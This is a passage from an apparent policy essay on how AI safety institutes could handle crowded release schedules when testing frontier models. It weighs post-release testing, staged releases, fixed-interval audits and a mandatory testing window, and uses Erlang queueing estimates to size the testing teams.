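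Institutes could also divide the work by subject, so that specialists don't need to learn a new field for each test. This already happens to some extent, perhaps without a joint plan. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra on biology, and AISI tested it on hacking. But dividing by subject shortens each test without reducing the number of models each specialist has to cover, so a cluster of releases like September's would still overwhelm a single biology team.

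### Testing after release

A facility that runs out of time can finish its work once the model is public. METR did this with two DeepSeek models in early 2025, without the company's involvement, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Late results can still help governments prepare and developers improve their safeguards. AISI published its hacking results for both Astra models on 1 December, two weeks after the newer one came out, although it had tested at least GPT-6 Astra before release.

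If the facility tests a model after release, harm can begin before testing ends, and the developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw the model. Testers who have only the public product are also restricted by its safeguards and, as Charnock and colleagues point out, its query limits. Testing after release therefore needs the developer's help almost as much as testing before release.

The results may also come too late to be useful. According to *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026), Neon replaced Argon in Google's Gemini app seven weeks after Google announced Argon. A facility that began a four-week test on the day of the announcement and then spent two weeks writing its report would have published one week before the replacement.

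Staged releases offer a better version of this remedy. Google gave Argon to trusted cyber defenders before releasing it to paying customers and subscribers. If the facility got access on the same day as the first group, it could test while few people had the model. But those defenders received Argon without its hacking safeguards, so some of the risk begins as soon as they have it.

Another option is to assess each developer at fixed intervals, regardless of what it is releasing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a four-week window. It examined the risk from agents that the companies use internally. A test before public release can come too late to catch that risk. The pilot shows that four rivals will take part in one assessment at once. A facility that relied only on fixed-interval assessments would learn little about a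 model released a month after its visit.

### A required minimum window

A required testing window would make developers schedule their releases around the test, whereas the other remedies fit the facility's work into the developers' schedules. The closest precedent is the EU Code's 20 working days, and its record is poor. Anthropic had signed the Code by August 2025, but AISI then got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. However, the 20 days are not a strict minimum, and the EU could not enforce the Code until August 2026. SecureBio got a longer window after that date, but there is no evidence that the law was the reason.

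A binding rule would delay releases, though not necessarily by 20 working days per model, because developers could write documentation, run their own tests and prepare their servers while the facility worked. The main burden would be that developers couldn't change the model during the test. Google released its four Gemini 4 models about 16 days apart on average, so four-week tests would have overlapped even if the facility had tested only Google's models.

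A required window also changes what happens when every team is busy. The developer now has to wait, so the facility misses no models but creates a queue. Erlang had a second formula for this case, which gives the share of models that have to wait:

C = cB / (c − a(1 − B))

If the facility tested 40 models a year and each test took three weeks on average, about 60 per cent of models would have to wait with three teams. The average delay across all models would be about two and a half weeks, if test lengths vary as much as the standard formula assumes. With five teams, 10 per cent would wait and the average delay would be less than a day. Clustered releases would lengthen both delays.

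Developers would have good reason to resist a queue of several weeks, since a rival outside the system could launch a model while they waited. To avoid such queues, member states that want a binding window would have to pay for spare testing teams that sit idle in quiet months. Finance ministries tend to regard that spending as waste.
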